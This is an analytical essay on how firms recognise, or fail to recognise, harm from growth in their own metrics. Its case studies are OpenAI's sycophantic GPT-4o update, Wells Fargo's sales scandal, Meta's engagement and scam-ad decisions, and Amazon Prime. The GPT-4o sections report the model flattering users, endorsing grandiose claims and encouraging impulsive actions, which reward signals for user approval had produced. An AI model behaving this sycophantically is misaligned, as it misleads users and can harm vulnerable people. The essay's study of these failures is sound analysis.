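GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI gave its fullest account of the faulty update on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November the New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

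Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the newspaper that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, which was controversial at the time. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal,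 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI learned what users liked from more than the buttons. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a broader shift towards training on user feedback. According to passages quoted in ziyunli's notes on the article, ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day which of two responses they preferred, and engineers kept relying on the results despite earlier warnings from some staff. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these preferences did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but daily use rose so sharply that someone who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. This strengthens premise 1 for chatbots, since training on what users liked raised the number of people who came back to ChatGPT.

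For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, picked the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those out on some users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model to judge how it behaved, which staff called a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had reported that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and that some testers found the model slightly off, but it maintains that nobody explicitly flagged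 sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The accounts may differ because a conversation on Slack did not count as a formal finding.

The safety tests did not settle the matter because they measured other things. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. When a chatbot praises a user's business plan, it is not helping a malicious user or disclosing anything dangerous. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had tests for problems such as deception too, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

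OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the impressions of a few experts. It launched the model, and attributes that decision to positive signals from users who had tried it.

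The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints followed almost at once. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot replied that this was incredibly powerful. Another user asked as a joke whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

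OpenAI spent two days monitoring how people used the update and what they said about it. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

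### How far OpenAI recognised the fault

The case is strong evidence that a firm can call a rise in its own metrics a failure. HH had won on both preference and daily return, yet OpenAI publicly described launching it as "the wrong call". OpenAI also committed to letting experts' impressions or imperfect measurements block future launches, even when A/B tests look good. It could not have made that commitment if it could define failure only as a drop in its KPI.

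A defender of the strong reading could reply that OpenAI changed its mind only when the update had begun to hurt the company. The A/B test measured a small group of users over a limited period, while the public launch brought ridicule from some of the company's most vocal customers. By Sunday, HH may no longer have looked like a success even by commercial standards. OpenAI has not published daily usage figures for those days, so outsiders cannot tell whether the KPI was still rising when it withdrew the model. But in its explanation, OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns.

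The reply is persuasive about detection. OpenAI had the testers' impressions before the launch and did not act on them. It acted after users complained. Its own monitoring over the weekend may have helped, but it has not described any internal alarm that would have led to a withdrawal without those complaints. HH was also unusually easy to catch because its flattery was crude enough to annoy people. A subtler version might have kept the same advantage in daily return without producing replies that users would screenshot and share.

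The version that OpenAI restored suggests that this is a real possibility. OpenAI had released this version, which staff called GG, in late March, and described its behaviour as more balanced than HH's. Yet Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. They report that OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

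OpenAI had a good reason to restore GG, because it needed a stable model within hours and an older one would have been worse at other tasks. But it judged GG by a different standard from HH, and in practice it recognised the fault only where complaints were loudest. It treated HH as a failure that required immediate withdrawal but left GG as the default, even though its chief executive thought GG had a milder form of the same fault.

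OpenAI's leaders had already received signs of more serious harm by email. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders got a wave of strange messages from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These emails are evidence against any version of premise 3 that says firms notice only their metrics. However, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress, so the company could not see how common such conversations were.

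Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had experienced mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that severe harm could accumulate among users while the company treated HH as a brief embarrassment that ended with its withdrawal. They do not show that the chatbot caused the crises or which version each person was using, and because journalists collected them one by one, they cannot be used to estimate a rate. Even a moderate increase in such cases might not have appeared in an A/B test of ordinary size.

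### Launch tests and growth goals since the rollback

OpenAI has since changed what it tests. In the post of 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and to let some volunteers try new versions first. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, and described GPT-5 as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. In October, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future releases, harms that its tests in April had largely left out.

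OpenAI has since reported encouraging results. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated graders rated 97% of responses from an October update to GPT-5 acceptable, compared with 50% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o on similar conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the update. OpenAI designed these tests and chose the conversations, and the clinicians who rated responses on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. However, an independent team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though not at spotting harmful patterns over a long conversation, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

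OpenAI made these improvements while ChatGPT was still growing, so it started looking for this harm without a fall in its KPI. Other things prompted it, including the emails, press reports, the study of heavy users it had run with MIT and, from August, a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide. Performance feedback theory is consistent with this if the company had by then adopted a second goal, with its own standard for an unacceptable result.

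OpenAI still pursued growth. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and in October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This response is consistent with performance feedback theory's account of how firms behave when rivals threaten to overtake them. Disappointing engagement led to a companywide alarm with a numerical target and a deadline, whereas about seven months passed between the strange emails and the decision to test every future release for the kind of distress they described.

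In December Altman went further and declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that he called in his memo for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. They add that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it.

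OpenAI also made its next models warmer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's conversational style when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it let people choose how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot should be. According to the technology news site The Information, ChatGPT reached 910 million weekly users but missed a goal of 1 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had since recovered because of the two updates, which were warmer and better at work tasks.

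A chatbot can be warm without flattering anyone, and the newer models may be both more popular and safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI would face a harder decision if a new version brought more people back each day but scored slightly worse on emotional reliance. In posts from May and October 2025, OpenAI committed to checking for this, but neither post gives a score at which it would hold the version back.

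## How internal warnings are filed as something else

Premise 4 is that warnings from outside the metrics never reach anyone with the authority to call KPI growth a failure. Outsiders know about the testers' doubts about GPT-4o only from interviews and OpenAI's own posts. At Wells Fargo, staff sold customers accounts that the customers had not asked for or did not need, and investigators could trace the warnings through more than a decade of emails, memos and case files.

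At Wells Fargo, employees rather than an algorithm did the optimising, but some of what happened there carries over to AI systems. Managers set goals for a sales number, about 100,000 employees looked for ways to raise it, and the bank copied whatever worked. For example, the head of the Arizona region took it from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly by putting intense pressure on staff, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. A recommender that keeps whichever variant raises its metric selects in much the same way.

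Bankers knew what they were doing, and many refused, called an ethics hotline or explained themselves to an investigator. An AI company gets no such warnings from its algorithm, so it has to rely more on its testers, researchers and users. It also has no equivalent of the banker to dismiss when something goes wrong, so any individual it blames will usually be a user.

### The cross-sell metric

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo measured it by the average number of its products, such as accounts and cards, per customer household. The bank published this figure from at least 2000 until the third quarter of 2016, according to a document from OFIA (2021), the US office whose judges hear cases brought by bank regulators. The bank called cross-selling "the foundation of our business model", as the Department of Justice noted when it settled with the bank.

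Investors watched the metric closely. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2020) against Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's branch division, the Community Bank, she told an investor conference in May 2014 that the metric had reached 6.17 products per household, up from 5.98 two years earlier, and that the long-term goal was eight. When an analyst asked why growth had slowed, the complaint alleges, she offered several harmless reasons but did not mention that the bank had begun to act against sales misconduct, which she knew was an important reason. Tolstedt neither admitted nor denied the allegations when she agreed to pay a $3 million penalty, which the SEC announced in *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle* (2023).

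Branches applied the strategy through daily sales targets. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Managers ranked staff, branches and regions against one another. They called the yearly targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

These details come from the *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, which Wells Fargo's independent directors published in April 2017. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors had an interest in showing that managers had misled them, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, but the report quotes many of the managers' emails.

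### The warnings

In August 2004, a manager in the bank's internal investigations group wrote a memo about "gaming", the bank's word for manipulating sales to meet goals or earn bonuses. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after revising theirs.

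The memo reached the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and managers in the Community Bank. Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up. That December, the task force working on gaming sent Tolstedt a memo that left out the first memo's findings.

Recorded allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. In 2011, the bank fired 13 employees of a California branch for claiming false referrals. They wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, saying that managers had condoned the practice and that it was happening across the Community Bank. In July 2012, the head of corporate security told senior auditors and others that ethics hotline calls, complaint letters to executives and confirmed frauds were all increasing.

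Regional managers also argued that the goals led staff to sell "junk" accounts, and that each year's goals built on the previous year's junk. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, took her concerns to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. He asked the Community Bank to explain its goals to a committee of senior managers in September 2012. The Community Bank's head of planning told the committee that "product/customer mismatch" was "managed within acceptable tolerance rates". When Tolstedt learned that Stevens had been talking to Loughlin, she told Stevens to stop.

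The same year, a project team led by the Community Bank's human resources staff advised Tolstedt's leadership to stop raising sales goals. The bank lowered the goals slightly for 2013, but they were still out of reach.

### One employee at a time

Wells Fargo had escalation paths, and people used them for years. The warnings had little effect on its sales goals because the bank classified each case as one employee's misconduct. An investigator determined whether someone had broken a rule, the bank usually dismissed anyone who had, and then it closed the case. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people this way between January 2011 and March 2016, but it treated none of these cases as evidence against its sales model.

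Managers at Wells Fargo took dismissals for sales misconduct as a good sign. In December 2013, internal auditors rated the bank's system for detecting such misconduct "Effective" because it found offenders and the bank fired them. When Stumpf learned that the bank was firing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, roughly 1% of the Community Bank's staff, he was pleased that the other 99% were behaving properly. The bank's directors point out that the 1% included only people who had been caught, and that a bank that fires a different 1% every year has a larger problem than any single year's figure suggests.

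The directors blame part of this on what they call a "transactional" approach in the departments meant to control risk. Human resources had records on almost every case but no way to combine them. The legal department concentrated on the cost of individual lawsuits, which was low. Over a year and a half, all the sales cases together settled for less than $1 million. Auditors checked whether procedures worked and left the business to find out why people were cheating. Some employment lawyers recognised from about 2011 that sales pressure was the root cause, but their department still saw the cases mainly as employees cheating the bonus scheme.

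The bank also deferred to its business units. A common saying was "run it like you own it". The Community Bank's risk officer reported to Tolstedt, and Loughlin could urge Tolstedt to change the goals but could not order her to. Anyone who connected the cases to the goals therefore had to persuade the people who had set those goals.

The board received even less information. Before 2014, reports to its audit committee grouped sales misconduct with embezzlement, falsified records and expense fraud, all of which seemed to have little effect on customers. After the Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in late 2013, management began listing them as a high risk, then lowered the rating to medium a year later. In May 2015 the city of Los Angeles sued, and the board's risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. A draft answer included the 1% figure, but managers and lawyers deleted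 it during a conference call, most likely because the Community Bank's risk officer called it unreliable. The committee instead heard about 230 dismissals from one investigation and was told that employees' intentional misconduct was the cause, not the goals.

Accurate figures for 2014 and 2015 reached a board committee in May 2016. The board learned the total of 5,300 only on 8 September 2016, from the bank's settlements with regulators and the city. Five days later, the bank announced that it would abolish its sales goals.

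Some of this was concealment, which better classification would not have prevented. But the case shows that premise 4 is too strong as worded. Warnings did reach Tolstedt and Stumpf, who had the authority to change the sales model, but mostly as reports about bad employees. The board had that authority too, and the bank abolished the goals within days of the board learning the total, although the scandal was public by then. A more accurate premise would be that warnings tend to reach people with authority only after someone has classified them in a way that leaves out the KPI. This supports the weak reading of the argument better than the strong one, because someone at the bank was always entitled to call its growth a failure.

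### The share of accounts that customers funded

Wells Fargo had a measure that could have linked the individual cases to the goals. Its funding rate was the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers had put more than a trivial sum. The rate fell steadily from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It began to recover in 2013, as the bank eased the goals and examined sales more closely, and had passed 95% by 2016.

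The funding rate fell as the goals became harder to meet, which suggests that the problem went beyond a few dishonest bankers. Allegations per employee also nearly tripled between 2007 and the end of 2013, but better detection could explain part of that increase. The funding rate is useful because it did not depend on anyone reporting a colleague.

The measure was imperfect. Customers leave accounts empty for many reasons, and because scrutiny increased at about the same time as the goals eased, the figures cannot show which did more to improve sales. Some bankers also learned to manipulate the measure by moving customers' money into new accounts, often without permission, to make them look funded. Investigators later identified about 1.5 million accounts that might have been opened and funded this way without customers' consent.

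The bank also tied pay to the rate. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if it fell below 85%, which gave them a reason to reach the minimum but not to exceed it. The head of the Arizona region reminded one district manager of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts" and told the manager to keep branches above the minimum, then 87.5%. She was treating a guardrail metric as an algorithm treats a constraint, giving up as little as possible to meet it. By the end of 2013, the rate also counted towards branch bankers' pay, so some of the later improvement might have been manipulation. But the number of accounts suspected of false funding fell from late 2013 until the data end in July 2015, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

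Senior managers knew about the empty accounts. They called them "slippage" and considered some slippage normal in any retail business. In August 2012, a member of the planning team compared some of the accounts to bread makers, which people buy intending to use but never use. He conceded that others should never have been sold, but warned that if the bank policed slippage too strictly, its staff would attempt far fewer sales.

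### Unauthorised accounts and unneeded ones

A sceptic could object that Wells Fargo is the wrong kind of example, because the argument about AI systems concerns genuine growth. At Wells Fargo, the metric rose because staff had corrupted it by forging signatures and inventing customers' email addresses.

The objection is right about the unauthorised accounts. A customer who never agreed to an account has not bought anything, so counting it as a sale is closer to faulty measurement. Empty accounts also cost the bank money, so opening them was partly gaming the metric at the bank's expense. But bankers also sold many products that customers agreed to but did not need, such as a second or third checking account. Those were real sales, so they are a much closer example of harm that raises the metric.

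Wells Fargo was worse at recording unneeded sales than unauthorised ones. Its investigators had a category for accounts opened without consent, which became the largest type of allegation, but they did not add one for unnecessary accounts until 2015. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the criminal settlement, similarly defines improper sales practices as providing products without the customer's consent or under false pretences. A customer who gave in to an insistent banker and signed for a useless account might fall outside that definition.

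The SEC took a broader view and found that from 2012 to 2016 the bank had encouraged investors to rely on a main metric inflated by accounts that were "unused, unneeded, or unauthorized" (*Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors*, 2020). The $500 million was part of a combined $3 billion settlement with the SEC and the Department of Justice. But the SEC acted on behalf of investors and planned to pay the money to them. It could act because the bank had told investors that the metric reflected customers' needs, and a firm that reports only minutes of use makes no such claim.

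It is uncertain how much the bad accounts raised the metric. Consultants working for the directors calculated that removing every unfunded account would have lowered it by at most 0.02 products per household in any quarter, and that also removing accounts with suspected false funding and potentially unauthorised credit cards would have lowered it by at most 0.04 in total. That is about a fifth of the 0.19 by which the metric grew in the two years before Tolstedt's presentation. In its order, the SEC nevertheless described the number of unused or unauthorised accounts in the metric as significant. The difference may be partly because the consultants' calculation did not cover debit cards. According to the complaint against Tolstedt, these were the largest category in the metric, and an unused card could stay in it for up to four years.

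The sales model could also be profitable even if many individual accounts lost money. The OCC, the bank's main federal regulator, alleged that pressure on staff produced more legitimate sales than the bank could otherwise have made. Managers believed that reducing bad sales would also mean losing some good ones, and one reportedly considered it acceptable to open ten poor accounts to get a good one.

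The financial harm to most customers seems to have been small. Brian Tayan, a Stanford researcher, reports in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* that the bank refunded $2.6 million in fees on 115,000 potentially unauthorised accounts. That figure excludes the misuse of customers' personal information, which the directors consider a harm in itself, and the time people spent closing accounts they never wanted. Until well into 2015, the bank's control departments counted only costs such as fees and penalties as "customer harm", and wrongly believed that customers had not paid any. Wells Fargo is therefore much better evidence of how a firm misclassifies warnings than of how much a rising KPI can harm people.

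### Other ways to file the same warning

Blaming a dishonest employee is one way to classify a case so that it does not count against the KPI. Wells Fargo used several others, and each has a counterpart for AI products.

| Classified as | At Wells Fargo | For an AI product | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actor | A dishonest banker | A malicious user | Dismissal or a ban |
| Misuse | Staff gaming the bonus scheme | Use that breaks the terms of service | Training or stricter rules |
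| User error | A customer who buys an account and forgets it | Someone who trusts a chatbot too much | A warning label |
| Edge case | Mismatched sales within "tolerance" | A rare conversation with a vulnerable person | A narrow fix, or none |
| Content problem | An account to close and a fee to refund | A harmful reply to block | Removal |

Any of these classifications can be correct. Some bankers were dishonest, and some people try to make chatbots produce dangerous material. Firms go wrong when they settle on a remedy for each case without checking whether such cases become more common as the KPI rises. A firm can check by counting the cases together, whatever their label, and comparing the rate between versions of a product or between light and heavy users. The directors' consultants did something similar when they compared misconduct at Wells Fargo with the difficulty of its sales goals.

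A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the same harm can be classified in more than one way. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company that August. In its November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. The company noted that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

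According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in the conversations for self-harm content, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could help. If that is accurate, the software handled the problem as separate messages, much as Wells Fargo's departments handled theirs as separate employees. This could happen without anyone missing a warning, because each flag could be correct while no one was responsible for adding them up.

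A legal defence is weak evidence of how a company classifies cases internally, since lawyers put forward every argument that might succeed. OpenAI had also given a different explanation in a blog post on the day the parents sued. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. That fault in the product could affect anyone who talks to ChatGPT for hours. Recording the death as a safeguard failure, rather than only as misuse by one user who broke its terms, would give OpenAI a reason to find out how many other long conversations had gone the same way.

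## What it costs a firm to call its main metric a failure

Premise 5 is that a firm cannot call growth in its KPI a failure without giving up some of that growth. Fixing a bug that lowers revenue creates no such conflict. Suppose an app earns $1 million a day and a bug cuts this by 10%. The firm loses $100,000 each day until it fixes the bug. Now suppose a new recommender raises the same app's revenue by 5% by keeping unhappy teenagers awake. The firm earns an extra $50,000 each day it leaves the recommender running, and withdrawing it costs about $18 million a year for as long as the gain would have lasted. If managers see a one in ten chance of a penalty for a year's delay, the penalty would have to exceed about $180 million for delay to cost more than withdrawal.

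Lost revenue is only part of the difference between the two admissions.

| Cost | Admitting a bug | Admitting that growth in the KPI did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Ends with the repair | Begins with the remedy |
| Missed targets | One bad week, which managers can explain | Lower targets for every team that counted on the growth |
| Investor disclosure | A one-off event | A new explanation of growth that the firm has already presented as good news |
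| Evidence for plaintiffs | A fault with a start and an end | Proof that the firm knew its normal product did harm |

In 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, admitted an error in its chatbot rules that it could correct with little loss of engagement. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed the chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, in one of the stories collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. When Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta removed them and called them erroneous. It kept the rules that allowed romantic role play with adults. Two people told Reuters that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had a principled reason to treat adults differently, because they can consent to such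 conversations. But restricting those conversations would also have reduced engagement far more than deleting a rule that nobody would defend in public.

### A metric for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed at Facebook (now Meta) would favour posts that started conversations between friends and family. The company also had a commercial motive, because people had been commenting and posting less during 2017. Engineers turned the new goal into a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, which the Wall Street Journal described in September 2021 using documents copied by a former employee, Frances Haugen. A like counted for one point, a reaction such as the angry face five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two users were.

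Facebook's new algorithm gave a furious comment as many points as a kind one. The company's researchers found that publishers and political parties had noticed this and were posting more outrage. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Data scientists also warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

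In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed several fixes to Zuckerberg. One would stop the algorithm from favouring posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already done this for posts about politics and health. Stepanov told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

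Zuckerberg's condition made MSI a guardrail metric, so a fix for MSI's own side effects could go ahead only if it barely reduced MSI. He may have had reasons to doubt that the fix would do much good. Facebook told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, and the experiments on its ranking algorithms described earlier found no significant effect on political hostility over three months. But according to Stepanov's account of the meeting, Zuckerberg did not ask whether the fix's benefit outweighed the reduction in MSI.

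### Scam advertising

The documents on MSI do not show how much money a fix would have cost, but Meta's staff did make that estimate for scam advertising. According to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025, Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to come from ads for scams and banned goods. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw some 15 billion of them a day. Automated systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be a fraudster, while the software that personalises ads tended to show more scams to people who had already clicked on one.

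Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. That threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster alone, because an advertiser with a 95% chance of being a fraudster is 19 times as likely to be one as not. Below the threshold, Meta charged suspects more to win an ad auction, hoping to deter them. It therefore also earned more from each scam ad it sold. Meta says its tests of the surcharge showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue.

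For the first half of 2025, managers told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take no action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. The limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it included revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried higher legal risk. If the team had used the whole limit on those ads, and no other advertisers had taken their place, it could have eliminated about 4% of that revenue. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

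A limit of this kind can be set in good faith. Walk proposed a similar one to strengthen responsible AI teams, giving each an annual budget of revenue it could "spend" on safer products without defending every dollar lost. Such a budget can protect a safety team or restrain it, depending on the budget's size and whether the team may ask for more. The 0.15% allowance was small compared with the problem it was supposed to address.

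Staff also weighed the revenue against the cost of being caught. In one document, they anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, they wrote that revenue from the legally riskier ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

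These comparisons overstate what Meta would lose by removing scams, because other advertisers would buy some of the space. If a fraudster would pay $10 for a slot and an honest shop $9, banning the fraudster costs Meta $1. This may partly explain how Meta could plan to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much larger change than 0.15% of revenue. But staff estimated that the most thorough remedy, checking every advertiser's identity, would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion on 2024's figures.

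Meta also abandoned a remedy that was working. In 2024, about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta disbanded the team after a "follow-up from Zuck", according to a document, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. In May 2025, an employee asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies behind a new wave of banned ads. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

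In 2024, Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. At that rate, fines for 1,900 ads would have equaled the roughly $342 million a year that Meta earned there from ads that broke its rules. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. The Taiwanese government says investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year, though verification was only one of several measures taken in that time. However, Meta found in its own tests that its system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, so it recovered much of the revenue and the harm moved to those countries.

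The scam documents are strong evidence for premise 5 and for the weak reading of the whole argument. Meta already had a failure criterion, since the ads broke its own rules. Staff believed they could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. Meta introduced it where the law made delay more expensive than compliance, which suggests that cost was the obstacle elsewhere.

Meta disputes this. Stone called the 10.1% estimate rough and said it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta has also moved towards verifying advertisers. Stone said in December 2025 that verified advertisers brought in 70% of revenue, and IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that the company wants 90% of ad revenue to come from them by the end of 2026. In October 2026 Rhode Island became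 the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. Meta calls the suit unfounded, and the state has yet to prove its claims.

In 2022 Meta classed the scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad user experience. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) lists them as an AI incident. It is an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The entry depends on Meta's leaked internal documents, which it cites, and an AI system wrote its classification.

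### Amazon Prime

Conversions can create the same problem as revenue or engagement. A conversion is a step a firm wants a visitor to take, such as buying or subscribing. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Cancelling took six clicks over four pages, in a process staff called Iliad. According to the complaint, Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected simpler versions because they would have hurt earnings.

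Shortly before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, within days of the trial's opening. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, so the claims about its leaders' motives remain allegations.

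Amazon can run an A/B test to count how many Prime subscriptions it loses when it adds a clear button for declining or cancelling. Some of the lost subscribers would have been glad to stay and others never wanted to pay, but the test counts both as lost conversions. A manager who wants the clearer button therefore has to argue for a change that looks worse on the dashboard.

### What the courts have decided

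A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. She said she had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine, and that addictive use had contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. In March 2026 the jury found that both companies had harmed her by negligently designing and operating their platforms, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jury also found that the companies knew of possible harm to minors and had failed to warn users adequately.

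The jury, which was not unanimous, awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages because it found "malice, oppression or fraud". It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The companies had argued that family history and problems at home and school mattered more than social media, and both said they would appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a California judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. The damages are tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion.

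The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's child exploitation laws and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal that decision too. CBS News reports in *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* that the total rose to $942 million after a second phase of the case, and that the court ordered Meta to introduce age checks and time limits.

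The largest case ended in a settlement, without a jury verdict. It went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California and three other states representing a larger group. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew about the risks and hid them from the public. Meta denied this. On 26 August the company agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Later reports put the maximum at $18 billion. Even at $1.7 billion a year, the payments are less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

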